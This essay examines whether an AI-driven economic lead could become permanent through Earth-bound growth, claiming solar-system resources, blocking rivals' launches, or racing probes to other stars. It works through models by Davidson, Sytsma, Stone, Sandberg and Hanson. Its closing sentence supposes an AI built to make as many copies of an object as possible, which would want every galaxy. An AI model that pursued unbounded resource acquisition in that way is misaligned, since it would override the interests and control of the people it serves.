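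Davidson thinks one country could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 73%, and the same rise would give China 67%. But Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far short of a majority. An alliance would need less growth. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, though a small error could mean their true share is below half.

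No country can make everything it needs, either. An American economy cut off from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-making machines, would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months for an economy that doubled every year. His example assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world kept its 40, the rest of the world would have the larger economy, and the formula would then favour it.

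Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Followers can imitate discoveries that the leader had to make. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training techniques from American firms. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph showing that the model did better when it computed for longer before answering.

Companies would spread their technology further by selling it. An American AI that directed German workers in German factories could earn its owner a great deal, but the robots they built would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks an alliance that extends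 current export controls on AI chips is most likely to attempt this, though a small group that had seized power might also try.

Copying could also be too slow to help. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, the leader would make what used to be a century of progress in the year that human engineers abroad took to copy a new machine. Followers could keep up only if they had AI nearly as good, either because the leader's companies sold it to them or because they developed it themselves a few months later. Whether the leader keeps control therefore depends heavily on how long it alone has the best AI.

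An alliance might also hesitate, or never begin, because its members fear being left behind later. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can combine and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear, and a single country has less to worry about because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

Davidson also considers a single company, which would need to own more than half of the world's physical capital, worth about $400 trillion, before a competitor developed equally good AI. If it bought $1 trillion of capital and had nine months left, its machines would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson initially thought such fast growth was unlikely, but later found it more plausible because the company could use much more capable AI than he had assumed. A company would also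 find it easier than a country to keep its technology to itself, since one management decides what to sell.

A model from the American research organisation RAND weighs copying against the forces that enlarge a lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, imagines two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. Copying shrinks both gaps. But better AI encourages wider use, and wider use generates experience that improves the AI, so each gap also enlarges the other. Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms. Without hardware limits and outside advantages, the quality gap x and the usage gap z change at the rates

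x′ = −ax + βz and z′ = ρx − bz

where a and b are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, and β and ρ measure how strongly each gap feeds the other. Both gaps close if ab is greater than βρ, and they widen if it is smaller.

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2, so either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and because βρ (0.81) is much larger than ab (0.04), the lead keeps growing even though the AI does not improve itself. In another example, a and b are 0.25 while β and ρ are 0.05 and 0.1, and the lead fades.

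Sytsma had no historical evidence for setting β and ρ, so he varied them between 0 and 1 across thousands of simulations. The simulations show that a modest lead could disappear or compound, but not how likely each outcome is. They also assume that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under its owners' control. In a fuller version, the leader spends its extra income on computing hardware that the follower cannot afford. Factories and solar collectors in space could serve the same purpose.

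### Making a lead permanent

Davidson's second argument concerns what happens after growth on Earth ends. Suppose the United States reaches 90% of world output because it has the best technology. When it runs out of useful things to invent, other countries can adopt the same technology and catch up. But if the United States has claimed the solar system's resources in the meantime, they will have little to use that technology on.

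William MacAskill makes the same argument in an essay for Forethought. He estimates that leaving space resources unclaimed would make the limit on industrial growth about a billion times lower. Rivals confined to Earth would face that lower limit however good their technology became.

Davidson finds a winner-takes-all contest for the solar system plausible but doesn't settle whether it would happen, which is the most important question for a land grab. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the solar system, which would only preserve the existing balance of power. Or it might get more than 99%, in which case even a modest lead would be worth a great deal. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist the second outcome if they saw it coming. The leader might calm them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or might win most of the resources regardless by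 arriving early.

Whoever captured even 99% of the Sun's energy might still not control everyone on Earth. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating terms to it. To gain complete control, a leader would need either a reliable defence against nuclear attack or enough people and factories off Earth to survive one.

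### Comparing the lead with the doubling time

A simple calculation shows when arriving first would produce a lopsided division. Suppose two rivals build identical factories in space, one of them a time L before the other. Each rival's industry doubles every D until together they have claimed everything, and neither can take anything from the other. When the second rival starts, the first has already completed L/D doublings, so it is larger by a factor of

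R = 2^(L/D)

From then on both grow at the same rate, so the ratio does not change. The first rival ends up with a share of R/(1 + R).

| First rival's lead | Share if industry doubles every month | Share if it doubles every year | Share if it doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 66.7% | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| 6 months | 98.5% | 58.6% | 52.9% |
| 1 year | 99.98% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| 5 years | 100% | 97.0% | 76.0% |

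With yearly doublings, a month's lead gives a split of about 51% to 49%, which hardly seems worth a race. With monthly doublings, a year's lead gives the first rival over 99.9%. The amount available does not affect the split unless the first rival claims all of it before the second begins. A five-year lead with monthly doublings would allow this, since the 44 doublings needed to reach the Sun's full output would take less than four years.

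*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the term "Dyson limit" for the moment when energy demand equals the Sun's whole output. An industry that doubled every year would need the energy of a second star one year later, but even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest one. The division of resources at the Dyson limit would therefore last for some time, unless one side took resources from the other.

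If growth speeds up or slows down along the way, the leader's final advantage depends on how much it grows during a last period as long as its lead. In Davidson's example, a 14-year lead made the leader 1.5 times as large as its rival at 3% annual growth, and 128 times as large once output doubled every two years. If waste heat or a scarce metal slowed the last few doublings, the leader's advantage would shrink again.

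The calculation assumes equal starting sizes. If the leader's first factory is s times as large as its rival's, the ratio becomes s × 2^(L/D). A country with 60% of world output that invested in proportion to its size would have s = 1.5. If it started at the same time as everyone else and grew at the same rate, it would get 60% of the solar system. To get nearly everything, it would need an earlier start or faster growth.

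Faster growth could easily outweigh an earlier start. Suppose two rivals start together, but one takes 10% longer to double. When the faster one has doubled 44 times, the slower one has doubled 40 times and is one-sixteenth the size. If both doubled yearly, it would take a four-year head start to produce the same gap. A follower that copied the leader's machines and improved them slightly could therefore overcome a long lead.

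A follower could also catch up with the leader by consuming less. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) simulates a swarm whose owners divide its power between further construction and use on Earth. In the benchmark case, 99% of the power goes into construction, and the swarm delivers between 10 and 100 trillion watts to Earth after about 45 years. If only 30% goes into construction, exponential growth doesn't begin for 115 years. At 10%, it still hasn't begun after 125 years.

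Suppose the first rival spends so much of its energy at home that its industry doubles only every two years, while a second rival starts five years later and doubles every year. The second catches up five years after it starts. An early claim is therefore worth less to a government under pressure to share the proceeds with its citizens than to one that can reinvest nearly everything.

The calculation also leaves out interference. A leader might use its greater size to stop the follower from building, and then even a small lead could be enough to keep control. A follower who expected to lose might attack while the gap was still small.

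### Stone's three stages

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks a contest inside the solar system could decide who controls the long-term future. He guesses that the contest for Earth will settle about 70% of that future and the contest for the solar system 30%. He leaves almost nothing for the contest for the galaxy because he thinks whoever held a Dyson swarm could probably stop others from leaving for the stars.

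Stone worries most about the cost of catching up. Suppose a company or country spends $500 million on collectors, which power the mining of asteroids for material to build more collectors. In his model, the collecting area is about 80 times larger after four years and about 150 times after five. A rival would have to spend $40 billion to catch up after waiting four years, or $75 billion after waiting five.

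The four-year figure implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months, close to the average in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, from which Stone developed his model. Forty billion dollars is less than two years of NASA's budget, so a large state could afford it. Stone's stronger point is that it might be impossible to build and launch that much equipment in time. If growth continued at a similar pace, the price would pass $10 trillion after ten years.

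Stone expects the first mover to have about five times its rival's energy near the end of construction. If energy doubles every seven months, a lead of only 16 months would produce that gap. Even a swarm that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about twenty billion times the energy humanity produces. Stone's figure for such a swarm, 700 million times Earth's energy, is wrong.

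Few people have worked out how long such a swarm would take to build. Stone estimates 20 to 60 years for a complete one, but he calls this range a subjective opinion, and it rests partly on his unpublished modelling. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. The article reports finding only one public analysis that combined a detailed engineering design with explicit assumptions about the AI available, which was Binder's work on energy. Stone's catch-up costs are therefore best read as illustrations of exponential growth.

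A first mover would gain more time if rivals failed to notice it. Stone suggests that it could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining. Thin collectors would be nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on, and others could stay hidden behind the Sun. He is only about 20% confident that such concealment could work, and even then he doesn't expect it to last long.

Even 20% may be too high. A collector has to face the Sun, so it appears edge-on from Earth only at certain points in its orbit. A telescope elsewhere in the solar system could also see collectors that the Sun hides from Earth. Collectors also give off heat, and a swarm that gathered as much sunlight as falls on Earth would emit about as much infrared light as Earth does.

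Stone's remaining point is that a rival could build closer to the Sun and shade the collectors farther out. Each side might then keep building inward until its equipment could no longer withstand the heat. A flat collector that absorbed all the light and radiated heat from both faces would reach about 330 kelvin at Earth's distance from the Sun. At a tenth of that distance it would reach about 1,050 kelvin, far too hot for ordinary solar cells. But surrounding the Sun at a tenth of the distance takes only a hundredth of the area, so a builder who could manage the heat would need much less material.

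Stone infers that the best design might win and that several owners might be unable to share the Sun's energy stably. This also weakens the case for a permanent first-mover advantage, because a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could build closer to the Sun and take an established swarm's light using much less material. The first mover would keep its share only if it could stop others from building there.

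### Would anyone get such a lead?

One power might come to dominate Earth before the competition in space begins. Under Davidson's formula, a leader with 60% of output could do so through growth on Earth alone. Expanding into space would then make that power's dominance permanent, but would not be what made it dominant. Stone's estimates partly allow for this. His model matters most if copying keeps several powers roughly level until they can all build in space.

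Those powers would have little reason to let one of them start a year early. The robots and factories needed for a self-expanding industry in space would also allow very fast growth on Earth, and everyone who had them would already be expanding. With monthly doublings, a year's delay would leave a rival 4,096 times smaller than the leader, so no government that understood this would choose to wait. The table's most extreme results therefore require that the follower be unable to start, because it lacks the technology or someone is stopping it.

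Stone replies that rivals may have different priorities. A weaker country could invest heavily in space while stronger ones competed for survival on Earth. In one of his scenarios, AI transforms robotics in 2030, and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them then begins building solar collectors with the machines it already has in space, about five years ahead of everyone else. With yearly doublings, that lead would give it a 97% share against a single, otherwise equal rival.

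The first to exploit the solar system would more plausibly keep control because its infrastructure was already in place than because it had built it in secret. Today, separate and poorly funded groups work on mining, power transmission and manufacturing in space. Combining those technologies into a self-expanding factory would probably take a programme larger than Apollo, and other governments would notice it. Some might still fail to respond, because an asteroid mining company would look like an ordinary business until its industry had grown very large.

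### Keeping others out of space

A leader could keep control without growing fast if it could prevent others from following. Control over access to space can develop through ordinary business. The Space Review reported in 2025 that SpaceX provided the vast majority of the world's launch capacity and devoted most of its schedule to its own Starlink satellites. Other customers therefore depend on a company that puts its own plans first.

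An essay in Phenomenal World (2026) argues that early occupation of orbits and radio frequencies also creates advantages that are hard to reverse. A determined state could still escape this kind of dependence by building its own rockets.

In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse examines whether debris, accidental or deliberate, could close off space. An actor already established beyond Earth might fill nearby orbits with debris to stop others from leaving. If this worked, it could turn a short lead into a very long one.

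He concludes that accidental debris would probably not do so. Even a runaway series of collisions would add little to the cost of leaving Earth, because a departing rocket crosses the crowded region in minutes. It could make satellites far more expensive to operate, since they stay there for years. Deliberate interference worries him somewhat more, but he expects that better shielding would let launches continue in all but the worst cases.

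In Forethought's summary of the research, *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse adds that an attacker would have to act covertly before others intervened, which would limit how much it could do. He therefore thinks inspections and monitoring agreements could work. He has since said that he at first thought deliberate debris might matter enormously for the long-term future, but now considers it "much less of a big deal". He thinks a first mover would be more likely to use debris to make catching up expensive than to trap everyone else on Earth. But he thinks there might be much better ways of blocking launches, which his research doesn't rule out.

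Even partly blocking a rival's access to space could matter, because any delay adds to the leader's head start. With yearly doublings, a rival that started one month late would get about 49% of the solar system. If interference held it back for another two years, it would get about 19%. A rival that had to use half its launch capacity for protection would also fall behind. It would land half as much machinery and lose one doubling, which is a year if industry doubles yearly but only a month if it doubles monthly. Blocking launches would do much less harm to a rival that already had machines in space that could make more machines from local material.

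## Can a head start decide who settles other stars?

A head start could decide who gets the nearest stars, but a faster probe could win the distant ones even if it left centuries later. Inside the solar system, rivals can reach the same asteroids within months or years, so the value of a lead depends mainly on how long it is compared with the time industry takes to double. But a probe would need years to reach the nearest star and millions of years to reach another large galaxy, which gives a rival time to build a faster probe and overtake it. The sender cannot bring the probe back because it carries only enough fuel to stop at its destination, and a radio message telling it to stand down may arrive too late.

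Nobody is close to launching a probe that could settle another star system. Centauri Dreams' *A Deeper Dive into the Proxima Centauri Swarm* (2026) reports that NASA and the private Breakthrough Starshot project are still funding research on sending a swarm of tiny probes to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star. These probes would send back data but could not build anything.

### What speed costs

The energy needed to give a probe of mass m a speed v is

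E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. As v approaches c, γ grows without limit and so does the energy, but the journey can never take less time than light does.

| Share of light speed | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Compared with 50% | Time to Proxima Centauri (4.2 light-years) | Time to travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | 8.4 years | 200,000 years |
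| 90% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 8.4 | 4.7 years | 111,000 years |
| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 39 | 4.24 years | 101,010 years |
| 99.9% | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 138 | 4.20 years | 100,100 years |

Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of light speed takes about as much energy as humanity produces in eight hours. Reaching 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much. The extra energy shortens the trip to Proxima Centauri by two weeks and the trip across a galaxy by about 900 years.

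### How a later probe can overtake

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out when a late start is worth it. Suppose a probe leaves for a star d light-years away at speed v₁, and a rival's probe follows L years later at speed v₂, with both speeds measured as fractions of light speed. The second probe arrives first if

L + d/v₂ < d/v₁

A probe travelling to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light takes 8.4 years. To arrive first, a rival that launches one year later must make the trip in less than 7.4 years, which requires about 57% of light speed and roughly 39% more energy per kilogram. Arriving a year ahead would require about 66% of light speed and more than twice the energy.

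These figures leave out braking. A faster probe needs more fuel to stop, so it weighs more at launch. With the exhaust speed Sandberg gives for fusion rockets, the overtaking probe would weigh about 2.2 times as much as the first and need three times the energy in total. With fission rockets, it would need about 15 times the energy. A one-year lead to the nearest star is therefore worth having, though a much richer rival could still overcome it.

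Over long distances, the lead gives almost no advantage. A probe crossing 100,000 light-years at half the speed of light takes 200,000 years. A rival that launches a year later can arrive at the same time by going only 0.0005% faster, which takes about 0.001% more energy. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by one billionth of the speed of light.

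### When no one can catch the leader

Nothing travels faster than light, so the fastest possible follower arrives L + d years after the leader's launch. The leader is safe if it arrives before then, which means that d/v must be less than d + L. Its speed, as a fraction of light speed, must therefore exceed

d/(d + L)

| Distance | 1-year lead | 10-year lead | 100-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 81% | 30% | 4% |
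| 100 light-years | 99.0% | 91% | 50% |
| 100,000 light-years | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A head start matters less for distant targets, because a faster probe launched later has more time to catch up. A probe with a one-year lead could be sure of staying ahead over 100,000 light-years only if it had about 1,400 times as much energy per kilogram as a probe travelling at half the speed of light.

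The same formula gives the latest time to call back a probe, since a radio message is a follower that travels at the speed of light. If a government launches a probe to Proxima Centauri at 90% of light speed and signs a treaty six months later, the order to stop will arrive after the probe does. Over longer distances a message would have time to catch up, but the probe would have to be built to obey it.

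A real follower could not quite reach light speed, because gas between the stars would heat it and dust would damage it. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12.2, or about 99.7% of light speed. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach about 99.995%. Over 100,000 light-years the rod would save about 330 years, so it could launch three centuries after the cube and still arrive first.

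If both sides reached the same top speed, the first to launch would stay ahead at every distance, but a one-day lead at launch would still be only one day after 100,000 years of travel.

### Growing before launching

A power with a fast-growing industry may reach the stars sooner if it waits. Project Daedalus, a British design study from the 1970s, described a 54,000-tonne fusion ship that could carry 500 tonnes past a nearby star at 12% of light speed. If the ship kept half of its possible change in speed for braking, it would cruise at 6% of light speed and reach Proxima Centauri in 70 years. A rocket's speed rises only with the logarithm of its fuel, so each doubling of the ship's mass adds only a little speed.

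Suppose the builder's industry doubles every year, and the mass of the ship it can build doubles too. After 15 years it could launch a ship of 1.8 billion tonnes, which would cruise at about 19% of light speed and arrive 22 years later. That makes 37 years in all, little more than half the time the early ship would take. The calculation treats the design as one simple rocket and assumes that the builder can find the fuel. If industry doubled every ten years, a ship launched after even one doubling would arrive slightly later than the early ship.

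Sandberg considers rivals with fully developed technology who start at the same time and can see what each other is doing. He assumes each can convert matter perfectly into energy. If a group makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, the probes leave with a Lorentz factor of γ = 1/f. With equal numbers of equally heavy probes, a group with twice the resources can give its probes twice the γ, and it wins every target.

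Travelling faster saves more time over longer distances. Raising γ from 10 to 20 would save about 380 years over 100,000 light-years but only six days on the way to Proxima Centauri. A week's head start could therefore secure the nearest star against a rival with twice the resources, but even three centuries would not be enough on the far side of the galaxy. If industry doubles every year, a one-year lead in building it gives that twofold advantage, so for distant stars a lead in growth at home matters much more than an early launch.

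A weaker group could respond by sending fewer, faster probes to a few good targets. The stronger group could do the same if it noticed, so the weaker one would depend on secrecy. A probe travelling to Proxima Centauri at half the speed of light would arrive first if the stronger group took more than 4.2 years to notice and respond. At the same speed, a probe to a star 100 light-years away would have to stay secret for a century.

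The richer side can also lose by heading straight for a distant star. In one of Sandberg's examples, it uses 80% of the solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light-years away, and gets there in 240 years at 83% of light speed. The poorer side can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives in 214 years. This fails if the poorer side gathers resources for less than seven years or more than 40. The richer side could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

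### Hanson's burning frontier

The discussion so far has assumed that each probe makes a single journey. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlement as a long series of journeys, each starting where an earlier one ended. Hanson wrote the paper to explain why we see no aliens, but the model applies equally to people or machines from Earth.

Space in the model is nearly empty except for "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony, and after some time the colony launches seeds of its own. Each colony chooses how long to stay, how fast and how tough to make its seeds, and how far to send them. On average, the number that survive the next flight is

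G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources available for launching, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer raises R. Faster or tougher seeds raise C, and longer flights raise A.

Suppose colonies at the front can regularly produce ten surviving seeds each. Some colony could then launch earlier, with a tenth of the resources, and still leave one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead, and the colonies that stayed to grow would no longer be at the front. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. At that point G equals 1, meaning that on average only one seed from each colony at the front succeeds, even if the colony launches an enormous number.

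Seeds at this frontier would be very tough. Halving the risk per light-year changes a seed's chance of surviving a flight to the square root of what it was. If one plain seed in a trillion survives, halving the risk raises that to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into a seed that was twice as tough.

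In Hanson's model, colonies that fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonies use up the resources that support rapid growth, while slow projects, such as collecting most of a star's light, may never be worth the time. An observer far behind the frontier would see a quiet region with plenty of unused starlight and a few untouched systems. Hanson thinks this might describe our own surroundings, but the model also predicts a visible wall of activity in the distance, which no one has found.

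In this picture, the original head start gradually stops mattering. If one wave of settlement starts a thousand years early and advances at 50% of light speed, a second wave at 51% catches up after about 25,000 light-years, well within the width of the galaxy. To do so, its seeds must be able to fly past systems the first wave has already taken, and Hanson assumes that seeds travel much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases.

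Hanson's result depends on several other assumptions:

- No one can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, so each oasis goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds moving at a large fraction of light speed.
- Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and each colony is free to act on its own.
- The process lasts long enough, over enough generations, for the fastest lineages to take over the front.
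- Technology no longer improves, and oases are similar to one another.

Enforceable claims would remove most of the pressure to leave early. If a colony could reserve the next star and arrive later, it would lose nothing by staying at home to grow. Hanson lists property rights and other coordination between colonies as topics for later work. He also leaves out slower waves that might follow the first wave and use what it left behind.

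The model is another reason not to expect a rush out of the solar system at the first opportunity. When the risk per light-year is constant, colonies at the front launch only after their local growth begins to slow. Hanson infers that settlers with these preferences would stay in the solar system until economic growth had stopped accelerating. This agrees with the Daedalus calculation, in which the builder does better by waiting while its industry is doubling quickly.

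### One long jump or many short ones

Selection of this kind needs many generations. Settlers moving ten light-years per generation would take 10,000 generations to cross 100,000 light-years. If one lineage left 1% more surviving colonies per generation than another, it would be only 3% more numerous after three generations, but about 10⁴³ times as numerous after 10,000.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy, which would avoid most of those generations. With so few steps, whoever launches the probes would have much more control over what arrives. The rivals would therefore compete back in our solar system, where they choose their probes' targets and speeds.

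The essay *Relativistic Colonization*, cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that competition might continue in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes are inactive for most of the journey. A rival's probe might instead collect gas and other matter along the way and copy itself in flight, so that its copies reach all parts of a galaxy at once. Even if the rival left ten thousand years after an inactive probe and flew at the same speed, its copies could take most of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide before the first probe's offspring had spread across it. A society on board might also invent ways to go faster.

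The essay predicts that such probes would use up a large share of the universe's resources as rocket fuel. But material in space is almost stationary compared with the probe, so the probe must either slow down to collect it or spend energy bringing it up to speed. A reader objected that a probe flying straight at 99% of light speed would beat one flying at 99.9% that kept turning aside for fuel. The faster probe saves only about 0.9% of the time, so a 1% longer route would cancel the gain. The author replied that stops could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 90% of light speed. Whether Hanson's kind of selection returns in flight depends on a refuelling technology that nobody has designed.

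### Would rivals use up what they were racing for?

Hanson's phrase suggests that a race would waste most of the resources the rivals were competing for, but his paper does not estimate the share lost. Sandberg finds that speed alone should waste little. To reach an extreme γ of 100 million, rivals would need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for γ = 2, and part of our solar system would be enough. They could then reach a region containing billions of galaxies.

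A race across a galaxy would also be too short to waste much of its starlight. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. If settlers took 200,000 years to cross a galaxy and used all its starlight for the race, they would use about 0.002% of what its Sun-like stars emit over their lifetimes. They could waste far more only if they found a way to turn the stars' mass into energy quickly.

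Rivals at top speed could still compete by sending more probes, or armed escorts. A simple contest shows how costly this might be. Two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, equally valuable one. They burn amounts a and b of what they own, and each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its effort. The first power ends up with

½ − a + a/(a + b)

Neither power can gain by changing its effort when a and b are both ¼. Each then burns half of what it owned to win half of the new galaxy, which they could have divided equally without burning anything.

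That result comes from assuming that twice the effort gives twice the odds. If the odds depend instead on aʳ and bʳ, each side burns r/4. With r = 0.01, where extra effort barely helps, each loses only half a percent of its holdings. Near the top speed, more energy saves little time on short trips, so chance delays would matter more and r should be small. On long trips, a slight gain in speed could decide the outcome until both sides reach the limit. Each extra probe could then add another chance of winning. Sandberg names this case as an exception to his finding of little waste. Nobody has shown which value of r fits a contest between probes, so the claim that a race would burn most of the cosmic commons remains unproven.

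Slow probes can also miss some distant galaxies entirely, because the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of reach before the probes arrive. According to figures in Sandberg's paper, a probe launched once at half the speed of light can get about four billion light-years away, while one near light speed can get about fifteen billion. The faster probe can reach roughly 55 times as much space. If the slower probe stopped every billion years to accelerate again, it could get about 7.5 billion light-years away.

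### Would the contest get that far?

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat the division of other star systems as one of the most consequential results of the AI transition. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first division might be permanent, in which case a few years of activity near the Sun could decide it.

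Stone, by contrast, expects control of the Sun's energy to decide who settles other stars. He compares a power that aims straight for Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, with one that builds a Dyson swarm first. The swarm's owner could block or intercept the lasers that push the other's probe, or those meant to slow it on arrival. It could also launch faster probes of its own. Stone acknowledges he may be in a minority, and attributes MacAskill and Moorhouse's view to earlier work by Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord.

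The overtaking calculation partly supports Stone. A cheap probe at 1% of light speed, like those Ivliev describes, would take 420 years to reach Proxima Centauri. A rival that later gained control of the Sun's energy could launch a probe at half the speed of light 411 years after the first one left and still arrive before it. Early, slow probes would therefore not secure a claim to the stars.

But the same arithmetic limits Stone's argument. At 90% of light speed, a probe to Proxima Centauri needs a lead of less than six months to be uncatchable. A power that expected to lose the contest for the Sun might have time to send a few such probes first. And if several powers shared the Sun's energy, none could easily stop the others from launching. Stone's conclusion holds if one power gains control near the Sun early enough to prevent departures, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern applies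 most directly if no power does.

Both views and the calculations above matter for ownership only if the first to settle a system can hold it. Hanson assumes the first seed to land keeps its oasis. Sandberg assumes claims are inviolable, because a defender able to turn matter into energy could destroy a system's resources before an invader took them. That threat would not deter an attacker who wanted to eliminate a rival and cared little about the resources.

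Holding a system may also require more than a narrow lead. Settlers who arrived a year before the next probe might have built a large industry by the time it came, but settlers who arrived only a day before it would have almost nothing to defend their claim with. No one knows whether even a year would be enough, so the case for racing to the stars assumes that the first settlers could defend their claim, which no one can yet test.

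## Which actors would want distant resources enough to race?

Even if the first settlers of a star system could hold it, someone would have to want it enough to pay for the journey. The actors most likely to value galaxies are patient ones whose goals could always be served by more resources. They would hurry only if they expected rivals to get there first.

### How discounting shrinks a distant reward

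Economists describe time preference with a discount rate. At a constant rate of r a year, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same benefit today. At 3%, a benefit 100 years away is worth about 5% as much, and one 1,000 years away is worth about one part in ten trillion as much.

The table includes two periods from earlier calculations. An industry that doubled every year would take 44 years to match the Sun's output, and a probe at half the speed of light would take 200,000 years to cross a galaxy.

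| Discount rate | Value kept after 44 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27% | 5% | 10⁻¹³ | effectively zero |
| 1% | 64% | 37% | 0.005% | effectively zero |
| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 37% | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 0.001% | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99% | 14% |

Quantity cannot make up for the longest delays. The 10 billion galaxies within reach hold about 10²¹ stars. An actor who discounted at 3% a year and valued every star equally would prefer one star today to all of them in 1,620 years. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. An actor would have to discount at less than 0.002% a year for 10²¹ stars at that distance to be worth more than a single star now.

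It is less clear whether the nearest stars would be worth racing for. If probes spread in all directions at a fraction v of light speed, and stars are as common everywhere as in Ivliev's count of 10,000 systems within 100 light-years, the number of systems reached grows with the cube of time. The present value of each new system falls exponentially at the annual discount rate r. Together, the systems are worth as much as 0.06 × (v/r)³ systems received today. At half the speed of light and a 3% discount rate, that is about 280 systems, ignoring the time needed to build anything there.

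Someone who valued every star equally would want the nearest ones even at an ordinary discount rate, but few governments value stars that way. An industry at Proxima Centauri could not power a factory on Earth, so a government that served only the people at home would gain very little from it. That government could supply them with energy from the Sun within decades.

### Why patience alone gives no reason to hurry

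Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every year of delay in colonising the universe is an enormous loss, because advanced technology could have supported vast numbers of happy lives in that time. But he thought utilitarians should try to maximise the chance that colonisation eventually happens, rather than hurry.

A rough calculation shows that a year's delay can put an enormous number of stars out of reach and still not justify haste. By Sandberg's figures, a probe that left now at close to the speed of light could get about 15 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that range by about one light-year, measured in today's distances. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable region shrinks by about three parts in 15 billion, or one part in five billion. That is about two galaxies a year, with some 200 billion stars in total, but waiting a million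 years would shrink the region by only about 0.02%.

A patient actor with no rivals would therefore lose little by being extremely careful. A precaution that raised the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth a delay of roughly 50 million years. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many writers now apply Bostrom's phrase to expansion that fails or goes badly, which is a much larger loss than delay.

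Rivals change this completely. Suppose that a year of further preparation would improve the expected result by a proportion g. Waiting is worthwhile if

g > r + ℓ + h

where r is the discount rate, ℓ is the share of resources that drifts out of reach each year, and h is the share that rivals would permanently take because of the delay. For a perfectly patient actor with no rivals, the right-hand side is one part in five billion, so almost any improvement justifies waiting. If rivals would take 1% of the resources for each year of delay, the threshold rises 50 million times. For an actor who discounts at 3%, the same rivals raise it only from 3% to 4%.

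Patient actors would therefore race only if they had rivals, but then they would have the strongest reason to race. Because a lead in industry near the Sun matters more for claiming distant stars than an early launch does, they would rush to build industry but not to launch probes.

### Goals that run out and goals that don't

Some goals require only a tiny part of the solar system's resources. A government that wanted to give everyone alive a thousand times as much energy as people use today would need about one twenty-billionth of the Sun's output. Once it had that, more territory would not make its citizens more comfortable.

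For other goals, more resources always add value, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose an actor values resources by their natural logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. Going from today's energy supply to the Sun's full output would add about 31 units of value. Going from one star to all 10²¹ reachable stars would add about 48. The second step adds far more energy, but this actor would value it only about one and a half times as much as the first, before any discount for the wait.

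An actor that achieves its goal in proportion to the resources it has would find the second step overwhelmingly more important, and would have reason to care about every galaxy. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible might have such a goal, and so might an AI built to make as many copies of some object as it can.

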